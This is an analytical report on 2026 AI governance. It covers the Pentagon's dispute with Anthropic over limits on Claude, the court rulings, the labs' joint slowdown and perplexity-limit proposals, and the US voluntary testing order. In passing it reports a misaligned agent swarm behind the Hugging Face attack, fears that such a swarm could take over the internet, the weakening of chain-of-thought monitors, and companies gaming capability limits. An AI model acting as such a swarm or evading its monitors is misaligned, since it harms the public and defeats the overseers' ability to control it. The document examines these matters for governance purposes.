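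Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If both sides meant what they said, they were mostly arguing about who would decide the borderline cases.

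### Threats and penalties

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because they treat Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

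Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic responded that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose such a broad ban.

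The formal designation, dated 3 March, was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts and did not affect the vast majority of customers. Fortune (2026) still called the move unprecedented.

Negotiations continued. Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in his four-page memo justifying the designation. Two days later he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

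### Who should decide what the military may do

The government's case starts from democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the law, and commanders answer for breaking it, but the head of an AI company is unelected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier of critical AI that reserves control over lawful uses leaves the military unsure whether its tools will work.

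Two episodes gave the Pentagon some grounds for worry. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but commanders can still reasonably object to a system in which they might have to call a supplier for permission.

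Amodei replied that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He presented the limits as judgments about what the model could safely do, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic was seizing a veto, because a supplier that helps its customer leave has little power to block what the customer does. It is a weaker answer to the worry about reliability, since replacing a model during a war takes time.

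Relying on the law to limit military use also leaves a gap. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is largely a departmental directive, which the department can rewrite, so the customer partly controls which uses are permitted. And if surveillance law has not been updated to address AI, "all lawful uses" includes uses the law does not yet forbid. Congress is better placed to close that gap than one company's lawyers, but a contract clause can cover it until Congress acts.

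### Two courts, two answers

According to the legal publication Lawfare, Anthropic sued twice because the Pentagon had invoked two supply chain laws and challenges under one of them must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
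| Risk it covers | Sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Reason the judges found for the exclusion | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

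In California, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could access, alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that they had denied it a fair chance to respond before punishing it.

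The D.C. Circuit judges saw the motive differently. In their April order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned in the September opinion that Anthropic might train a future Claude to refuse tasks the military considered lawful, because it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and the Pentagon cannot stay on an old version forever. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive.

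That reasoning could cover almost any AI supplier, because every developer shapes its models through training. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during the May hearing, which also describes the models that replaced Claude. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would have limited the law to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

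The rulings conflict less on voluntary safeguards than their outcomes suggest. Lin protected Anthropic's right to argue publicly for its limits and overturned penalties that went far beyond the Pentagon's own purchases, but she also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor. The D.C. Circuit also allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its contractors' military work. As things stand, a developer may criticise the military freely, but it can lose all its defence business if it keeps a limit the military rejects.

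Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had apparently not decided by early December. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude again.

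### What rivals accepted

The Pentagon already had other suppliers. GenAI.mil had launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department then added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. OpenAI announced a new deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Under Hegseth's January order, all such contracts should contain the "any lawful use" wording.

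OpenAI's deal lacked the constraints Anthropic had sought, though it reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked, but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken the business from Anthropic. Anthropic could not stop a forbidden use or even notice one. If OpenAI's technical layer blocks certain requests, it might restrain the military more in practice than a contract clause that nobody outside the Pentagon can check.

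Whether a rival's terms set the same limits in different words depends on whether they prohibit anything the law allows. Suppose one contract bans mass surveillance of Americans and another bans only unlawful surveillance. They forbid the same things as long as the law forbids all mass surveillance. If a new method of combining data on millions of people turns out to be legal, only the first contract prohibits it. The second also weakens whenever the law does, without being renegotiated. Terms that allow "any lawful use" are compatible with the second ban but not the first.

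Anthropic's limits were also narrow. Amodei said in June that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have violated its limits. Anthropic had objected to weapons that act without human control, and much military use of AI does not involve such weapons.

### Why the limit bound the company but not the use

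Anthropic's refusal applied only to its own models, so the Pentagon could still buy a model from a company with looser terms. A supplier's limit on use can restrict a buyer only if every capable supplier keeps the same limit or the buyer cannot easily switch.

The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge* cites a Bloomberg report that in early March Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud. That probably explains the long phase-out, and perhaps the threat to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. It also gave Anthropic some bargaining power, which declined as soon as other models were ready for the same networks. Even if a supplier uses such power to win better terms, it can expect the buyer to look for alternatives before the next contract.

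Punishing one supplier also influences the next. In the two-firm game, the customer premium favoured full safeguards by only half a point, so a government penalty larger than that on any firm that keeps full safeguards makes cutting them the better choice again. The government tried to take away Anthropic's business with other customers as well as its own, which an ordinary customer cannot do, and every other AI company could see what might happen if it refused.

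Rivals could have refused the same uses, which would have left the Pentagon without an alternative supplier. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in March, in a personal capacity, but their employers stayed in the military market. A firm that also refused would have given up military revenue and risked the same treatment as Anthropic, with no assurance that the others would join it.

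### What refusing cost Anthropic, and what it gained

The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, since it was asking a judge for protection, and the D.C. Circuit called the financial risk "relatively contained". But Anthropic had to decide whether to keep its limits before it knew how any court would rule, so the dispute is a harder test of a safeguard than a product delay of a few months.

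Some losses did follow. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fears and doubts. The venture firm 1789 Capital abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions. After the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The designation does not require this, but cautious contractors may well do it anyway.

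The clearest gain was public support from prominent people and groups. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists more than a dozen briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups that include 149 former judges, retired military leaders and technology trade associations, and one supporting the government, by Thayer. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and Catholic theologians also urged the full court to rehear the case. Many of these supporters were defending free speech or limits on executive power, and might have done the same for a company whose safeguards they disliked.

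Evidence that the refusal won customers is much weaker. Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined Anthropic's Mythos programme in April, less than two weeks after Lin's first ruling, so the dispute did not drive away its largest partners. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos that month as well. But they all wanted an unusually capable model, and would probably have wanted it just as much from a company that had signed the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI and Google employees signed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that the refusal may have helped it recruit, though signing a brief is weak evidence that someone would change jobs.

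Anthropic kept these two limits in the same week that it gave up its promise to pause. Pausing could have left it behind the leading AI developers, while refusing the Pentagon put revenue at risk but let it keep building better models. This may be why Anthropic was willing to refuse the Pentagon alone even though it thought it could not keep up if it paused alone.

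## The companies' proposals to slow down together, September to December 2026

Anthropic would not pause alone, but in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading developers slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, agreed with him the same day. Over the next twelve weeks OpenAI and Anthropic published data they had kept secret, disagreed about how to measure progress, and released stronger models.

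### How rivals came to ask for a slower pace

The idea had been developing since early summer. In a June essay from the Anthropic Institute on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successor, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

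After the Hugging Face break-in in July, employees of several AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Leo Gao of OpenAI, a signatory, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to protect itself.

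In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and warned that AI threatened humanity. Amodei published his essay days later, on 12 September. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a surge of public and congressional outrage that week but doesn't present the essay as necessarily a direct response to Coxon. Anthropic had been moving towards the essay's position since June, so the resignation probably affected its timing more than its content.

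*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned swarm of agents might do if it were more capable. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

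He says he rejected earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those problems. Now they can, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a slowdown is only as useful as the safety research that companies do during it. A company that spent the time on better training methods would advance faster afterwards.

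### What Anthropic promised without conditions

Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which is to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access to the company. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. That agreement depends on Anthropic's rivals and partly on governments. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

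The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine its model training as well as its finished products. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes teams with offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic planned, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to bring in several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would also monitor how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

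This kind of access would let outside evaluators check models that a company never releases, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. It could also make restraint easier to sustain. Hidden breaches weaken restraint in the repeated two-firm game, and evaluators could expose them sooner.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Those supervisors work for the regulator and the bank cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic's evaluators would be there at Anthropic's invitation. Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers, which would make the arrangement more like bank supervision.

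Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but didn't commit SpaceXAI to anything, and Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres. OpenAI matched a rival's safeguard within a day, which is a small example of a race to the top. But admitting evaluators only reduces a company's privacy and may embarrass it. It doesn't by itself delay a product.

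### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

The second step raises a problem under US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. As Felstead explains, they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, which means that the companies' reasons don't matter. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a joint pause is in form a promise among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

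The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett set out four versions of a scheme in which a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities and stops work on any that fail. Felstead assesses the legal position.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
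| Joint agreement | A promise to the other developers | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |
| Shared auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests everyone's models | Easier to defend, but one firm's failed test still halts another's work |
| Legal requirement | A statute | Largely none |

For a pause to work, companies need firm commitments, notice of each other's test results, ways to check compliance and consequences for cheating. These features also make a pause legally dangerous, because a plaintiff could use every one of them to prove that an agreement exists.

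A safety defence might not succeed even if a court agreed to weigh benefits against harms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by tests and monitored by outsiders, because the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't customers. But finding out could take years of litigation, and a company's lawyers would also have to consider the risk of triple damages.

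Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Critics describe this as a request for an antitrust exemption. Even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, so full protection would have to come from Congress. Felstead prefers something narrower than a general exemption, such as federal guidelines on which safety agreements courts should weigh rather than condemn outright, or a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds.

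### Whether the companies need an exemption

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in Washington Monthly, calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime. The charge has some support from OpenAI's Altman, who said, according to ABC News, that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. Most of what the companies had promised by then was also plainly lawful, because each can admit evaluators, publish data, run more tests or delay a model without making an agreement with a competitor.

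However, Felstead had identified the legal obstacle in June, before the companies' September campaign, and does not side with them on a general exemption. The obstacle is real only for a binding agreement on pace. If the companies use it to explain why they have not taken steps they could take alone, it is reasonable to call that explanation a "ruse".

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that the firms are free to slow down now. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) contains a blunter version of this view: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel."

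Sacks is right about the law, since a company that slows down on its own has made no agreement. Whether his reply also solves the companies' problem depends on which version of the two-firm game they are in. Keeping safeguards in the game corresponds to slowing down, and cutting them corresponds to racing. In the original game, a firm's payoff is 1 lower if it slows down than if it races, whatever its rival does, so both firms race even though each is free to slow down.

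An exemption alone would not help them either. If the firms may lawfully agree but a firm that breaks the agreement faces no penalty, the payoffs are the same as before. They would also need an expected penalty above 1. If embedded evaluators caught four out of five breaches, the penalty itself would have to exceed 1.25. An exemption matters because it could let firms write such a penalty into a contract that a court would enforce.

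Sacks's reply works much better in the version where racing alone earns only 2.5. There a firm does best by slowing down if it puts the chance that its rival will do the same above two thirds. Three chief executives saying publicly that they want a slower pace might be enough to get there, with no contract and no exemption. (Public statements that look like bargaining could themselves help a plaintiff argue that the firms had agreed.)

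Which side is right depends on how much a short lead is worth. Amodei believes AI is starting to build its own successors. If so, a lead of a few months could grow into a large one, and the original game is the better guide. A reader who doubts this has more reason to agree with Sacks. OpenAI's two pauses, in August and September, show that a leading company can stop part of its work alone for about two weeks without serious competitive harm, but they are little evidence about a six-month pause.

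### Who would gain from a slower pace

Some critics thought the companies wanted a slowdown for commercial reasons. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for an end to open source and for concentrating power in Anthropic. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reports a similar warning that the campaign would push aside US companies that favour open models. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI spend money.

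These theories predict that companies would favour different rules. A company that wanted to shut out smaller rivals would favour costly testing that every developer must complete before release. It would have less reason to favour a fixed cap on capability, which would stop the leaders first and let everyone else catch up. Anthropic has asked for required testing and a government power to block unsafe models. Those rules could well be hardest on developers of open-weight models, who cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI's proposal in November was closer to a cap.

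The theory about spending may be true, but that would not make the proposal worse. If training runs have become very expensive, both companies save money when both slow down, which raises the payoff from mutual restraint. Askell and colleagues list a higher payoff of this kind as one of the conditions that make cooperation more likely. An agreement is easier to keep when it also saves its members money, though their enthusiasm would probably fade once money became easier to raise.

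### A limit that moves

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a way to measure each company's progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned the idea into a general policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

They set out two principles. There should be "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and they urged every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

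The industry would first set a limit on some shared measure and a safety milestone. No developer would train a model past the limit until the milestone had been reached, and the industry would then set a new limit and milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He expects these monitors to become less reliable as models get stronger. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him asking for a standard that specifies "what concretely we'd need to achieve" before going further.

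A limit that moves only after a company has proved something still holds back a company that can't prove it, so the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) goes too far in *People must remain in control of the future* when he calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But someone has to judge the proof. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If each company judged its own milestone, the arrangement would resemble OpenAI's decision on Astra, when the company set the requirements and then decided that it had met them.

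The proposal also leaves an antitrust question unresolved. Pachocki wants "common limits" that developers "are committed to not crossing". In his reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, describes companies "individually" using the measure and each adopting the limits. Companies take little antitrust risk when they decide separately, but a lot when they jointly commit not to build better products.

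### What perplexity measures

Language models first learn by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a two-token passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If a better model gives both tokens a probability of 1/2, perplexity falls to 2.

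Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the pretraining loss, and a lower value is better. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39 and that of 2 is 0.69. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values from Pachocki's article, shown in the first column of numbers below. The other two columns follow from these values if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard.

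| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Level that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Level where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

Small differences in the score correspond to very large differences in ability, so a limit would need precise measurement. The window in the last row is only 0.02 wide. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of unseen text.

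Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. For example, two models might predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 117. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens, its loss is 0.90 per token. If the other divides it into 170, its loss is 0.69 per token, and it appears to have reached the danger window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion if all the companies used the same test text.

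Perplexity still has advantages over the obvious alternatives. Models quickly get close to full marks on most benchmarks, which then can't distinguish between them. One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, observed that a limit on computing power would miss improvements in how efficiently companies use it. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Kaplan accepts that perplexity helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so it can also warn a company early.

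A given score doesn't show which dangers to expect. Pachocki writes that he does not know what abilities will appear in the next window, and that developers may not be testing for them yet. A limit might therefore be most useful as a stop for investigation, at a point companies choose before they know what they will find.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on 4 December but listed three drawbacks of using pretraining loss as a limit.

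A limit on loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage of training that follows pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

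OpenAI's history supports him. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart. An industry limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed almost all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. The measure has become more informative since then, because pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3.

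Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game a limit. Under a cap, a company would want a worse score, and it could change its training at almost no cost to worsen the loss without weakening the finished model. Embedded evaluators might catch a deliberate trick if they could read the discussions behind it, but they would find it harder to object to a change that also had a plausible technical purpose.

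A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Citing Kaplan's article, Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The limit would then delay progress only until it was raised.

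Anthropic may have a commercial reason to dislike the measure, because a crude per-token comparison would make its models appear closer to the limit than OpenAI's. But Kaplan's examples are all OpenAI models, so the difference between the two companies' tokens can't explain them.

The two scientists also disagree less than they appear to in the exchange. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to keep loss as a measure while also tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination of measures would be harder to game and would miss less, but it would also give companies more to argue about. For example, they would need a rule for a model that is over the limit on one measure and under it on three.

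### What the companies had carried out by early December

OpenAI was the first to give up some secrecy by publishing its perplexity scores, although Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic published its loss curve 12 days later, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". Askell and colleagues expect trust to grow through exchanges like this one, which happened without an exemption or a new law.

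In September Anthropic said it planned to embed evaluators and OpenAI said it would follow, but those statements don't show how many evaluators later started work or what they were allowed to see. The companies had agreed to develop common safety standards under a White House accord, which Altman cited when he endorsed Pachocki's proposal, but they had not agreed on any limit to capability or pace.

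OpenAI was also the only one of the two companies known to have slowed its own development. It paused training in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and used it to argue for shared rules that would stop careful companies from falling behind. But OpenAI made both decisions in response to faults in its own models, and would presumably have made them without Amodei's essay.

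Both companies released stronger models in November: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from Anthropic. OpenAI's scores show a very large improvement in pretraining from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further improvement in its next, unreleased model. By the measure OpenAI itself recommends, its progress was speeding up while its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. None of these releases broke a promise. Amodei had said that pacing does not mean halting training, and Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman said it does not mean stopping innovation.

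By 2 December Amodei had published a second essay, which proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. A law based on these principles would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals. It would also bind developers that never endorsed a slowdown.

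## The United States government's choice of voluntary rules

The legislation Amodei proposed would reverse nearly two years of federal policy. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has repealed the main federal requirement on frontier developers, tried to stop states from imposing their own requirements, and asked companies to volunteer for testing and audits. The administration had alternatives, including binding rules that some of the companies wanted.

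### How federal policy became voluntary

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report how they trained and protected their most powerful models and what red-team tests had found. The order mostly instructed federal agencies, and it gave no official the power to block a release. President Donald Trump repealed it within hours of returning to office in January 2025. The repeal ended a reporting requirement but not a licensing system, because the United States had never had one for AI models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, later said the Trump administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (Newsday, 2026).

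States could still pass their own laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also put some states' broadband funding at risk and asked White House advisers to propose a federal law that would override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so pre-emption normally needs Congress.

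On 20 March 2026, the White House (2026) published a legislative framework that asks Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. It also asks Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to rely instead on existing regulators and industry-led standards. Existing regulators mostly oversee particular uses, such as medical devices, and none is responsible for overseeing how a company trains a general-purpose model. If Congress adopted both requests and nothing else, a developer's own safety policy would be the main rule on how it builds its models.

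The same framework asks Congress to require that AI services likely to attract minors reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. For frontier models, it asks only that national security agencies have the skill to understand the models and make plans for the dangers, partly by consulting the developers. The administration was therefore willing to impose legal duties on AI companies, but chose not to ask for any on catastrophic risk.

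### The testing order of 2 June 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April pushed the administration back towards testing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, called in Wall Street chief executives to warn them about the model, and the White House drafted an order giving the government early access to similar models. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony on 21 May. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony.

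The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in four steps.

1. The government develops classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
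3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline at any step, and the order's terms prevent it from being used to create a licence or approval requirement. A developer that takes part can hand over its model for "up to 30 days", so one that does so for two days has complied. The order gives the NSA no power to delay the release, even if it finds something alarming in that time.

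The scope is narrow as well. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at cyberattacks would not qualify, even though the companies' own policies cover both dangers. The access period also depends on a planned release, but most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in seven weeks later came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### From 90 days to 30

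The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports, without naming companies, that the White House dropped that version after the industry complained of overregulation. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The only other notable change BGR found gave the Commerce Secretary a role in consultations. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two versions nearly identical.

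The length of a voluntary period was worth lobbying over because a published figure sets expectations. Under the earlier draft, a company could have offered 14 days out of a possible 90, but it would have looked uncooperative.

There was also a security argument for the cut. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February, and outside partners, who used it to find and fix flaws, got the model 42 days later. Thirty days of government access could have fitted inside that period, while 90 days, counted from 24 February, would have delayed the partners' access until late May. But short tests miss things. OpenAI reported in July that limited use by its own staff had exposed kinds of failure that pre-release testing had not.

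Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, but their support is unsurprising because the order required nothing of them. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, still treats the order as significant because it set up classified tests and a review period that the administration had not had before. A later Congress that wanted to make testing compulsory could use much of the same system.

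### A framework the public could not read

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details with developers. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the resulting framework. The signers ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but they wanted to know the standards, requirements and structure of the review. They also argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and make it easier for those companies to capture their regulator.

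The test questions should stay classified because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly. It is less clear why the public shouldn't know how long reviews last or what happens when a company refuses one. If outsiders can't tell which companies took part, a company risks little embarrassment by staying away, and embarrassment is the main penalty in a voluntary scheme.

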